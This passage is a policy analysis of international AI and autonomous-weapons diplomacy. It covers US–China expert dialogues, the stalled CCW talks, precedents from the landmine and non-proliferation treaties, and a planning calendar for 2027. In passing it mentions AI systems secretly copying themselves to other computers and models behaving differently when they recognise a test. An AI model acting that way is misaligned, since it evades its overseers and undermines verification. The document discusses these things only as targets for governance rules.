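The more useful lesson for AI is that the negotiators banned the tests they could observe from outside and postponed the rest. By that reasoning, a rule against copies of an AI system reaching other people's computers has a better chance than a rule about events inside a laboratory, although a hidden copy would be much harder to notice than an explosion in the atmosphere.

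### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the 2024 nuclear statement

The best-documented unofficial channel between the United States and China on military AI is the dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy began in October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, Fu and Allen (2020) describe the first three rounds, which were held in Beijing, in Munich and online and dealt with military systems that use AI. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation provided funding, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

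Much of the work concerned vocabulary. At the twelfth round, in February 2025, the two sides put forward 20 terms for AI risks and each wrote its own definitions of nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Negotiators can compare these definitions, which are not agreed language, to see where the two governments might use the same word for different things. Such a difference causes less trouble if it is found before a text is signed.

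Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that five years of discussions in the dialogue laid the groundwork for Biden and Xi's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, also from Brookings, lists agreements to emphasise human control over nuclear decisions among the dialogue's contributions.

The public record supports part of this. The dialogue began well before the statement, and people with access to both governments took part. Colin Kahl, who has led the American delegation, was Biden's under secretary of defense for policy. But Washington had already promised human control in 2022, so it did not need the dialogue to reach that position. Concordia AI credits the official Geneva talks of May 2024 with producing the nuclear agreement. Brookings is also judging its own project, and no negotiator's account or government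 document appears to trace the wording to the dialogue.

Years of discussion could plausibly have made the statement easier for Chinese officials to accept, and the participants may know of evidence they can't publish. Outside readers can confirm only that the dialogue came first and covered related topics. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) makes the more modest claim that such talks let people explore a subject before governments have fully developed their positions. That would still be useful for self-replication, on which neither government has published proposed wording. A future dialogue could make its influence easier to judge by publishing dated drafts, even if it withheld the drafters' names.

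### Vague lines, possible proxies and missing mandates

Critics can fairly call the scientists' texts too vague to verify. The Beijing statement gives no figure for "serious financial losses", and Futurism complained that the Venice text was unclear about the risks and how they might arise. The scientists can best reply that they wrote the lines to establish what to measure. The Venice text added the idea of thresholds, and the London text named the systems at risk from cyberattacks, including hospitals, water supplies and power grids.

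Better verification may also become possible. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) argues that systems could keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and that cryptography could confirm some of this to outsiders without exposing the model's weights. Such records would suit a rule on unauthorised copies. Dong, who works at the Tsinghua centre, also accepts that models may behave differently when they recognise a test and that governments will still argue about where to put red lines. These methods don't yet make the red line on power seeking verifiable, so it would be better to leave that one out of a first negotiation.

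The suspicion that participants are proxies has some basis. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister for foreign affairs, and John Allen, a retired American general, led the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, according to the South China Morning Post. Xue Lan, who signed several IDAIS statements, chairs China's national committee on AI governance. Participants with no ties to their governments would be more independent, but few officials would listen to them. The practical answer is to disclose participants' government ties and not treat any signature as a government's consent. Concordia AI similarly warns that Chinese experts' published views help to shape debate but do not reflect official policy.

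Another check is whether the texts contain demands that would embarrass the signatories' governments, since proxies would be expected to avoid them. The London statement calls for developers to delay the release of some frontier open-weight models, although China promotes open-source AI. It also calls for legal limits that the Trump administration has shown no wish to accept. This doesn't prove that every signatory acted freely, but neither government would likely have written the whole text.

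Experts also have no mandate from the people their rules would affect. None of the affiliations listed for the first four IDAIS meetings is in Africa, Latin America or India. The scientists only propose, and a government takes political responsibility when it tables the text, but by then the scientists have already chosen the subject and most of the terms. Inviting researchers and diplomats from the missing regions to work on the non-paper would give them a say while the wording can still change. The UN's scientific panel has broader membership and an official appointment, but it is not allowed to recommend prohibitions.

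An official mandate can make experts' mistakes harder to correct. In 1958, before the Pugwash proposal, governments appointed experts to design a monitoring network for a test ban. Within two months, the experts agreed on a plan for about 170 land-based stations. When American scientists then found that underground explosions were harder to identify than the plan assumed, the Soviet side at first refused to reopen the plan, because the experts' report had become a negotiated position. Unofficial scientists can correct a mistake more easily, and the tests for self-replication are still changing, so it makes sense to let them settle the technical definition before a government turns it into policy. It also makes sense for the government's text to include a date for revising the definition.

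## Recognising a stalled forum and moving the issue elsewhere

A well-drafted text can still go to a forum that never adopts it. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. They still have no treaty, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years. Campaigners were already calling the forum deadlocked in 2022, but no government has opened treaty negotiations anywhere else.

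### What the expert meetings settled

In 2013 the convention's parties asked their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Three such meetings followed, and in 2016 the parties created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which has since worked under a series of mandates. United Nations (2022) gives the wording of the 2022 mandate, and later UN documents give the next two.

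| Period | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Discuss the questions the weapons raise | Three informal meetings |
| 2017–2021 | Examine the weapons as a formal group | Eleven guiding principles, 2019 |
| 2022 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" | A report without any prohibition |
| 2023 | "intensify the consideration of proposals" and elaborate measures | A report that weapons unable to comply with the laws of war must not be used |
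| 2024–2026 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" | Agreed elements, September 2026 |
| 2027–2028 | Elaborate an international instrument | Report due in 2028 |

Support for new law grew a great deal. In 2018 only 26 of the 88 participating countries backed a ban, according to Meduza (2018). A French–German proposal for only a political declaration also failed, although Russia was ready to accept it. By August 2026, 130 countries had supported some kind of binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The talks probably contributed, but so did the use of drones in Ukraine.

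The group's most useful product is its list of elements. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, proposed a draft in 2024, and delegations worked on it for the rest of their 30 formal meeting days. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross said that the draft before the last session captured much of what the group had discussed.

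Russia and the United States then had parts of the draft removed. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the final version no longer mentions ethics, the design and development of weapons, or whether a system is predictable and traceable. According to RBC-Ukraine, the two delegations spent about 15 hours on their amendments, and the text no longer requires a human to check targets identified by AI before a strike.

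The group adopted the rest by consensus in early September 2026, so both countries have accepted a description of the weapon and the principle that complying with the laws of war requires human judgement and control. The elements also restrict systems that cannot comply with those laws. But governments have not agreed whether to ban any weapon that existing law would allow, or whether the rules should be binding.

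### Four votes in the General Assembly

Supporters have also raised the issue of autonomous weapons at the General Assembly every autumn since 2023. In the First Committee, 164 states supported the first resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). The campaign counted 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025, and the number rose to 163 in October 2026.

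The opposition changed more than these totals show. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the 2024 text when the plenary adopted it by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). In October 2026 the United States and Israel joined them, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among nine states that abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

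The resolutions have gradually come closer to calling for a treaty. The 2024 resolution set up a two-day meeting in New York, which 96 countries attended in May 2025. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) mentioned the expert group's work "with a view to future negotiations". Anews reports that the Red Cross describes the October 2026 resolution as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument.

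Not all 163 can be counted as supporters of a treaty outside the weapons convention. About 100 states backed binding rules at the November conference. By September, 76 had said they were ready to negotiate, 70 of them parties to the convention. A sponsor planning to leave that forum needs to know how many states would negotiate without the United States and Russia, and nobody seems to have published that figure.

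### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties hold a Review Conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November. Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had called the conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to rein in killer robots intensifies as AI weapons advance*. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument that would prohibit or restrict the weapons. They wanted states to agree on the instrument within a year.

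On the first morning, Russia prevented the conference from adopting an agenda by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, moved the work into informal consultations, and formal sessions remained blocked for much of the week. On the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at him over the exclusion of several non-member states, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday the 21st.

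Other governments besides Russia opposed a binding text. "Some people are hiding behind Russia," a Brazilian diplomat said, according to Notizie.it's *Armi autonome letali* (2026). The United States also opposed binding rules, though diplomats told The Guardian that its delegation looked for a compromise while the Russians deliberately delayed. The American delegates mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control in Shenzhen that week, but they did not accept a treaty on it. RBC-Ukraine reported that the United States had proposed a five-year timetable.

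China's position is less clear. According to Antena 3's account of a Guardian report, China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to. Yet it had abstained in the Assembly a month earlier, and the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde described its position as a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". At a preparatory meeting in September, China's delegate asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A sponsor could ask China to confirm in writing that it is willing to support a protocol.

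European governments were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland co-sponsored the proposal for a treaty, but Britain resisted binding rules. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred the vague term "international instrument" to a binding protocol. In the final hours, several of the treaty's supporters softened their demands because they feared "leaving the conference empty-handed", as the Brazilian diplomat put it.

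### The mandate to "elaborate"

According to Thöni, the conference agreed to draw up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems over two years. The expert group must work by consensus and report to a meeting of the parties in 2028. It will consider how the laws of war apply to these weapons, along with "other possible measures". According to Anews, it is also expected to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a protocol to the convention.

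Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that Thöni told reporters some delegations refused the word "negotiate". The new mandate uses "elaborate" instead, which is not necessarily a weak verb. In 2019 the General Assembly created a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one five years later. The mandate's more serious weakness is that it calls for an "instrument" without requiring it to be binding.

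The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". Her view is reasonable, because the previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, while this one covers the instrument itself and sets a date. An unnamed diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

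The Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to keep talking for a 14th year. The criticism is stronger because the consensus rule has not changed. Any party can block the draft in 2028, as it could in 2026, and the published terms do not provide for moving the work elsewhere if that happens.

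The decision is only a partial negotiating mandate, because it assigns the drafting and sets a date but doesn't specify that the text must be binding. If the United States and Russia discuss specific prohibitions at the group's first sessions in 2027, Nakamitsu's reading will look more plausible. If they go back to debating whether new rules are needed at all, the mandate will probably have achieved very little.

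### Signs of a dead end

Long talks under a consensus rule can succeed. The Conference on Disarmament, a separate body in Geneva, set up a working group on chemical weapons in 1980, began drafting a treaty in 1984 and finished in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. The result was one of the strongest disarmament treaties ever written. The length of talks is therefore a poor test by itself of whether they have stalled. What happens to the text and how governments spend the time are better signs.

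Repeated mandates are a bad sign when they don't lead to a text that restricts anyone. The chemical weapons draft became longer and more detailed over the years, while delegations cut the autonomous weapons text in its final week. Acheson (2021) reported in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* that closed-door talks had produced a compromise without a negotiating mandate. Two years later Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, said the next mandate was designed to give "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". That was a little too harsh, because the delegations did agree on the elements.

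Time lost to procedure is easier to measure. In November 2023 Russia objected to observers, and the parties held their whole annual meeting informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The 2025 meeting was cut from three days to one and ended after 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will (2025), which also reported trouble finding a delegation willing to chair the next conference. In 2026 the procedural dispute prevented the Review Conference from doing its job of reviewing how the parties apply the convention. A single procedural dispute may be genuine, but by the third a sponsor should assume that the dispute is a way of avoiding the subject.

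A weaker word is a warning only if the sentence as a whole gets weaker. "Negotiate" became "elaborate" in November, but since 2021 "possible measures" had been strengthened to "elements" and then to an "instrument". The September cuts are more worrying because they removed specific duties. A sponsor should list the words that would restrict somebody and check after each session how many are left.

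Countries that block agreement have also faced very few consequences. When the 2021 Review Conference failed, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* spoke of new hope for treaty negotiations in 2022. No government opened negotiations, and the parties agreed on another mandate instead. Russia could reasonably expect the same outcome again. In a September 2026 statement, its delegate called the weapons convention the best possible platform, warned that discussions elsewhere would be counterproductive, and said Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

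A government that opposes any new rule but strongly favours a particular forum may do so because the forum can't adopt one. It may also have a better reason, such as the one Britain gives, that the convention brings together the legal, military and technical experts. A sponsor can try to find out by asking the objectors which restriction they would accept and by what date. If they have no answer, their presence in the talks is worth much less to the sponsor.

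### Three treaties made elsewhere

Governments have moved three weapons bans out of stalled forums. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons last adopted a protocol in 2003, on unexploded munitions. Antena 3, citing The Guardian, overlooks this protocol when it says there has been no new law under the convention in 30 years.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
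| What had stalled | Weapons convention restricted mines in May 1996 but did not ban them | Weapons convention refused a mandate in November 2006 | Conference on Disarmament, deadlocked since the late 1990s |
| The exit | Canada's invitation, October 1996 | Oslo conference, February 2007 | General Assembly vote to negotiate, December 2016: 113–35–13 |
| Text adopted | September 1997, without a vote | May 2008, by 107 states without a vote | July 2017: 122–1–1 |
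| In force | March 1999 | August 2010 | January 2021 |
| Major states outside | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | The same six, and Brazil | All nine nuclear-armed states |

Two proposals stalled at the 2006 Review Conference, one on cluster munitions and one on anti-vehicle mines. Norway took cluster munitions to a new process and had a treaty text 18 months later. Nobody did the same for anti-vehicle mines. According to a UN summary record, South Korea's delegate regretted at the close that states were not really willing even to negotiate about them. Twenty years later, those mines still have no protocol of their own. The campaign against cluster munitions was more energetic, so the change of forum doesn't explain the whole difference, but the comparison does show that waiting has a downside.

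The landmine treaty had the greatest effect on countries that stayed outside it. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them for decades. Some of this restraint began before the treaty, since Congress had suspended American exports in 1992. The restraint has also weakened. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022, and in November 2024 the United States decided to supply some to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which border or lie close to Russia, have since left the treaty. The ban influenced outsiders most when their armies thought they could manage without mines.

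The cluster munitions treaty had a smaller effect. The last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016, after foreign orders had fallen and the weapons had gained a bad reputation. But the American government kept its stocks and began sending them to Ukraine in 2023, where Russia was already using its own. Lithuania left this treaty too, in 2025.

No nuclear-armed state has given up a weapon because of the nuclear ban, and these states' programmes have continued much as before. Supporters can point to banks and pension funds that no longer invest in the companies involved, and they argue that the treaty will make the weapons less acceptable over time. UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* notes that the treaty's first review conference was due in November 2026, only five years after it took effect. It is early to reject the supporters' argument, but a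 campaign that needs results this decade can't rely on it.

### What this means when the holdouts build the AI

An autonomous weapons treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would probably influence outsiders less than the landmine ban did. Armies were finding mines less useful in the 1990s, but autonomy is becoming more useful to them every year. Journalists could also photograph a mine and its victims, whereas the software that chose a drone's target may leave no trace. The treaty could still bind the states that joined, including buyers of such weapons. If it restricted transfers, it could shrink the market for exporters that stayed outside.

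The nuclear ban is the closer comparison for limits on frontier AI systems, because the countries likely to stay out have most of the capacity. Unlike the nuclear ban, a treaty on frontier AI could put some pressure on those countries through market access, but only if large markets joined.

Leaving a stalled forum works much better for bans on conduct that takes place in many countries than for bans on conduct that takes place in only a few. If 100 states outlaw AI social scoring, people in those states have some protection even if China and the United States never sign. If 100 states without frontier developers ban the development of superintelligence, their people gain no comparable protection.

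For autonomous weapons, the parties also have an option short of moving the issue to another forum. Under Article 8 of the weapons convention, any party can propose a protocol, and the UN Secretary-General then asks the others for their views. If a majority agrees, he convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the majority at 65, and 70 parties have supported negotiations in principle. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority can therefore bring about a conference, but opponents would claim a veto over its result. No state appears to have used this route yet.

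### When to leave

Sponsors usually decide about leaving at the end of a conference, when everyone is tired and any result looks better than none. The softening in the early hours of 21 November is a good example. It would be better to decide the conditions beforehand and publish them. A sponsor should move the issue when all four of these are true:

1. The forum has missed a milestone that the sponsor announced at least a year earlier.
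2. The states responsible have not proposed any restriction that they would accept.
3. Another government has agreed to host the negotiations, and enough states have promised in writing to take part without the objectors.
4. The resulting treaty would do something useful even if the objectors never joined.

For autonomous weapons, the milestone could be a single draft by September 2027 that contains at least one specific prohibition. The expert group has met twice a year, and its second session ends in late summer or early September, so supporters would know the result just before the First Committee meets in October. They could have a resolution ready to open negotiations in 2028. They could also announce this plan now, along with the number of states committed to it, so that delay has a consequence. If the group meets the milestone, they should stay until the 2028 meeting. If that meeting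 then fails to adopt the text or authorise negotiations on a binding version, they should leave without accepting another mandate.

The third condition was probably missing in 2021. Many states wanted a treaty, but no government did what Canada and Norway had done. The fourth condition is partly a matter of judgement. It is met for autonomous weapons if a treaty binds many likely buyers and users, but for self-replicating AI it is met only if the members include major developers or markets those developers depend on. A sponsor of that red line should stay in contact with the United States and China even when progress is very slow.

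Leaving a stalled forum also has disadvantages. It removes the objectors' veto, but the other states lose the chance to question the objectors' military experts and win concessions from them. Russia and the United States accepted the September elements inside the weapons convention, and both would probably deny that their consent applies in a treaty conference they had opposed. China might also find it easier to stay away from a new process than to object openly in the old one. The move also takes time and money, although it can be quick. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told delegates that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, which is how long the cluster munitions process took from its first conference to the final text.

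States that move an issue to a new forum should keep their seats in the old one. In 2011 the United States and other large producers tried to add a protocol to the weapons convention that would have allowed many of the cluster munitions banned by the 2008 treaty. About 50 states objected, most of them supporters of the ban, and that was enough to block the protocol under the consensus rule.

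## Ordering the forums and dividing the effort

A sponsor that works in more than one forum has to decide which to press first. It can start with the United States and China and then ask the UN to endorse their agreement, start with a broad UN text and use it to press the two powers, or pursue both at once. The best-known case of great powers going first is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

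### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty was made

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and its other members promise not to acquire any. The idea came from a smaller country, Ireland, which raised it at the UN in 1959, and in November 1965 the General Assembly backed a treaty as a step towards nuclear disarmament, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which negotiated the treaty in Geneva, and wrote the main text in private.

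On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate but identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters* records that they left out the article on inspections because they could not agree on it. The American note that circulated the draft, also published by the National Security Archive, offered it for "discussion and negotiation", and other governments asked for many changes. Mexico wanted to move the promises on disarmament and civilian technology from the preamble, where they were not binding, into the treaty's articles. Sweden wanted inspections to extend gradually to the nuclear powers' civilian plants.

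The two powers presented a complete text in January 1968, and the Assembly's First Committee debated it from late April. Mexico then proposed further amendments. American officials tried to maintain a united position with the Soviets against these amendments but had to accept some. The sponsors also softened the Assembly's resolution by changing "endorses" the treaty to "commends" it, as the UN General Assembly's *Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) shows. The committee approved the text by 92 votes to 4, with 22 abstentions, according to the IAEA. The plenary voted two days later, on 12 June, less than ten months after the identical drafts. The vote was 95 to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968).

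| What non-nuclear states wanted | What they got |
|---|---|
| A binding duty to disarm | A duty to pursue negotiations "in good faith", with no deadline |
| Access to civilian nuclear technology | A right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information |
| A limited duration | 25 years, then a decision on extension; the United States had wanted no limit |
| Inspections for everyone | Compulsory inspections only for states without nuclear weapons |
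| A promise that nuclear powers would not attack them with nuclear weapons | A Security Council resolution about helping victims of such an attack |

Several governments resented the result. Some Italian officials complained of permanent "second class" status, and Brazilians called the treaty an affront to their sovereignty. In a report, the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs judged that the concessions were "more apparent than real" and gave delegations under American and Soviet pressure a pretext to vote in favour. France had attacked the treaty and abstained, so it had reason to belittle the concessions. But the American documents partly support its view. In April 1968 officials in Washington planned to consider "minor non-substantive changes" if these would win votes.

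The Assembly's endorsement did not guarantee that countries would join the treaty either. Israel and Pakistan voted for the text in committee but have never joined. Brazil, Argentina and France abstained and joined only in the 1990s. Still, only five more countries have built nuclear weapons since the treaty opened for signature, although American intelligence had warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 had reasons to do so. Scholars disagree about how much the treaty contributed to this.

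### What would be different for AI

Non-nuclear states had some bargaining power over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to stop them from getting the bomb, and the treaty couldn't do that unless they joined. It asked little of the two powers themselves. A US–China limit on training frontier models would instead restrict the two countries that wrote it and would need few other signatures at first, so other governments would have little to bargain with.

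A rule to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists would be much more like the 1968 treaty. Washington and Beijing would both benefit from it, and they would need help enforcing it from every country where someone might run a stolen or downloaded model. Bessent has spoken about this kind of rule. It is also the kind most likely to revive developing countries' fear of being shut out of a technology.

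Governments asked to endorse such a rule should use that leverage before the vote. They could ask for several months to propose amendments, and for a duty on the United States and China with a deadline. For example, the rule could require both countries to publish test results for their own companies' models by the end of the following year. In 1968, non-nuclear states accepted a disarmament duty that had no deadline, and governments still argue about whether the nuclear powers have kept it.

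### Starting with the UN, or doing both

The history of the treaty also partly supports starting with the UN. The Assembly had called for a treaty years before the joint drafts, and its 1965 resolution included language on disarmament that non-nuclear states could quote to the powers. But serious drafting began only in 1967, after the United States had dropped a plan to share control of nuclear weapons with West Germany and other allies. The Soviet Union had strongly opposed that plan. China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, had also alarmed both governments. The Assembly probably influenced the terms of the agreement more than it influenced the powers' decision to make one.

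Starting with the UN gives smaller states a say while the wording is still open. It suits bans on conduct found in many countries, such as social scoring, but is less promising for frontier AI. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on a specific issue, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. An early vote can also do harm, because American diplomats who have voted against a sentence in public will find it harder to accept it in private.

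Working in both forums at once avoids waiting for either, and a setback in one need not stop work in the other. But it takes the most resources, and a government that dislikes the wording in one forum can seek a weaker version in the other.

### A simple estimate

A rough calculation can show what the choice depends on:

value = chance of adoption × share of relevant activity covered × chance of compliance

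The table applies it to a limit on training dangerous frontier models. **The numbers are invented for illustration**, though the shares are based on the distribution of known computing power. The 0.25 assumes that China supports the resolution.

| Text | Chance of adoption | Share covered | Chance of compliance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN resolution without the United States | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.035 |
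| US–China deal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.054 |

The value is roughly the expected share of the activity that the text would bring under the limit, which is 3.5% for the resolution and 5.4% for the deal. The deal has the higher value even though it is seven times less likely to be adopted.

But a resolution might also make a deal more likely. Suppose its adoption raises the chance of a deal from 10% to 15%. A deal that both governments have adopted is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the extra five percentage points are worth 0.027. The resolution has a 0.7 chance of passing, which reduces this to about 0.019. Adding that to the resolution's own 0.035 gives 0.054, the same as the value of a deal with a 10% chance.

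Five points may be too high an estimate, because there is little evidence that Assembly votes have influenced US policy on AI at all. The vote could even annoy the White House and make a deal less likely. If it lowered the chance of a deal by five points, the resolution's value would fall to about 0.016.

The ranking also changes easily. If the chance of a deal is 5% instead of 10%, the deal's value drops to 0.027 and the resolution ranks higher with no other change. The two are equal at about 6.5%. Nobody can forecast diplomacy well enough to tell 5% from 10%, so the estimate can't settle the choice. It is more useful for finding out where two colleagues disagree, since one may think a deal is hopeless while the other thinks governments will ignore the resolution.

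The estimate's largest omission is how much difference a team's own work would make. With these numbers, raising the chance of a deal by one percentage point is worth as much as raising the chance of the resolution by about eleven. A campaign with contacts in twenty UN missions and none at the US Treasury might still do more good at the UN. The estimate also leaves out how strict each text would be, how long it would take, and whether other countries would consider the result fair. The shares will change too as more countries and companies become able to train such models.

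For a limit on frontier systems, it probably makes most sense to start the UN work early and hold the vote late. Definitions, evidence and informal consultations can help the bilateral talks without forcing Washington to take a public position. The sponsor can then decide each September whether to ask the Assembly for a vote. If the two powers have produced a text, the Assembly can improve and endorse it. If they haven't, there is less reason to wait, and a resolution that starts negotiations becomes more attractive.

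### How forums help and hinder one another

One forum can set a deadline for talks in another. The Assembly had asked for a full report on the non-proliferation talks by 15 March 1968. In December 1967 the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov told American officials that the non-nuclear states were ganging up on both powers, which left only a month or two to settle the article on inspections. Moscow accepted the American wording in mid-January. The Soviets also wanted the treaty for their own reasons, but the approaching Assembly debate gave both sides a reason to agree. Governments could use the May 2027 Dialogue the same way, by asking the United States and China to report there on what counts as an AI incident.

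Evidence prepared for one forum can also be used in another. In October 1967 a group of consultant experts gave the Assembly a unanimous report on nuclear weapons, which called a freely negotiated agreement against their spread "a powerful step in the right direction". The UN's AI panel may not recommend such a ban. But its next annual report will inform the May Dialogue, according to the United Nations, and delegates could use the same findings at the Swiss summit seven weeks later. Agreed language is even easier to reuse if the government being asked to accept it has accepted it before.

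Forums interfere with each other most obviously when they produce rival texts. While the superpowers were preparing their joint draft, Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that non-nuclear states should give up nuclear weapons only as long as the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. An American negotiator saw this as a rival to the treaty. Fanfani's idea was arguably fairer, but a government that disliked the treaty could have supported his proposal and then signed neither. AI already has several such alternatives, including the Paris declaration and Guterres's proposed framework. A sponsor can reduce the problem by presenting its ban as an addition to these.

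Delegations also run out of time. The Geneva committee spent so much of 1967 on non-proliferation that it could not properly discuss foreign military bases or general disarmament, both of which the Assembly had asked it to take up. Small missions still have this problem today.

One government's delay can lead others to delay. Pakistan would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless India did, and the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, expected Brazil's hesitation to delay Argentina and Chile. With several forums, a government can also use one as a reason to wait in another, for example by saying at the UN that it is waiting for the US–China dialogue, and in the dialogue that it is waiting for the UN's scientists. Each text should therefore have its own deadline and no clause that makes it depend on progress elsewhere.

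### The calendar for 2027

Where governments have not published dates, the table gives the usual season.

| When | Event | What to finish beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | A new UN Secretary-General is due to take office; the US presidency of the G7 begins | A one-page brief for each; G7 officials start work on texts in winter |
| Probably March | First weapons expert session | Written wording for at least one specific prohibition, by February |
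| 3–4 May | Global Dialogue, New York | Written submission, probably by late February; a friendly delegation by March |
| Around June | G7 leaders' summit | Wording agreed by ministers' officials in spring |
| 21–22 June | Geneva AI Summit | Draft with Swiss officials by early spring |
| Late August to early September | Second weapons expert session | Decision on whether to seek an Assembly mandate |
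| From mid-September | New General Assembly session | Sponsor state and non-paper by June |
| October to early November | First Committee | Draft resolution by mid-October |
| At short notice | US–China rounds | A two-page draft, ready from January |

The next Secretary-General may be appointed late. By 4 December the Security Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a candidate, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had the most support, with 11 of the 15 members, but two permanent members opposed her. Some diplomats think a current under-secretary-general could act as caretaker from January. A caretaker would probably be reluctant to press governments on Guterres's framework, so supporters of the framework should not wait for the appointment before looking for a sponsor state.

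The date of the Global Digital Compact review also needs checking. Tanner and colleagues place it in May, alongside the Dialogue, but the Compact schedules the high-level meeting for the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. A sponsor who has wording ready by May will be prepared for either date. The Dialogue runs back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology for development, so many delegates will have development in mind, and a proposal that includes help with testing models should be better received.

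The Geneva summit takes place in June alongside the ITU's annual AI for Good meeting, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. A campaign can meet technical experts and government delegations on one trip, which matters if it has little money for travel.

The US–China rounds are the hardest to plan for. News of the round expected on 27 November 2026 appeared only six days earlier, so anyone who starts drafting when a meeting is announced will be too late.

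The busiest period for advocates is February to April, well before most of the meetings. The Dialogue, the Swiss hosts, the G7 and the weapons experts will all need wording in a span of about ten weeks. A team that schedules its staff around conference dates will leave them without assignments in the months when they could have the most influence.

### Two ways to divide the year

The next table compares a team of three full-time staff with a coalition that has thirty across a dozen organisations. The small team works only on unauthorised self-replication, while the coalition also works on autonomous weapons. The figures are in person-months and are meant as a starting point.

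| Work | Team of three | Coalition of thirty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared text, definitions and tests | 8 | 40 |
| Geneva AI Summit | 14 | 60 |
| Washington and Beijing, including the G7 | 5 | 80 |
| General Assembly | 5 | 80 |
| Global Dialogue | 1 | 30 |
| Weapons expert group | 0 | 40 |
| Reserve | 3 | 30 |
| **Total** | **36** | **360** |

The small team should finish its two-page text by the end of February, send it to the Dialogue as a written submission and do no further work there. From March to June it should spend nearly all its time on the Geneva summit, where it needs a few developers and two or three governments to adopt the wording. One person should keep in touch with the people who advise the US and Chinese negotiators. After the summit, the team can offer whatever wording remains to a sponsor state for the Assembly. It can't campaign for votes in a hundred capitals, so if it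 has no sponsor by July, it should spend the autumn checking whether the companies that signed in Geneva are keeping their promises.

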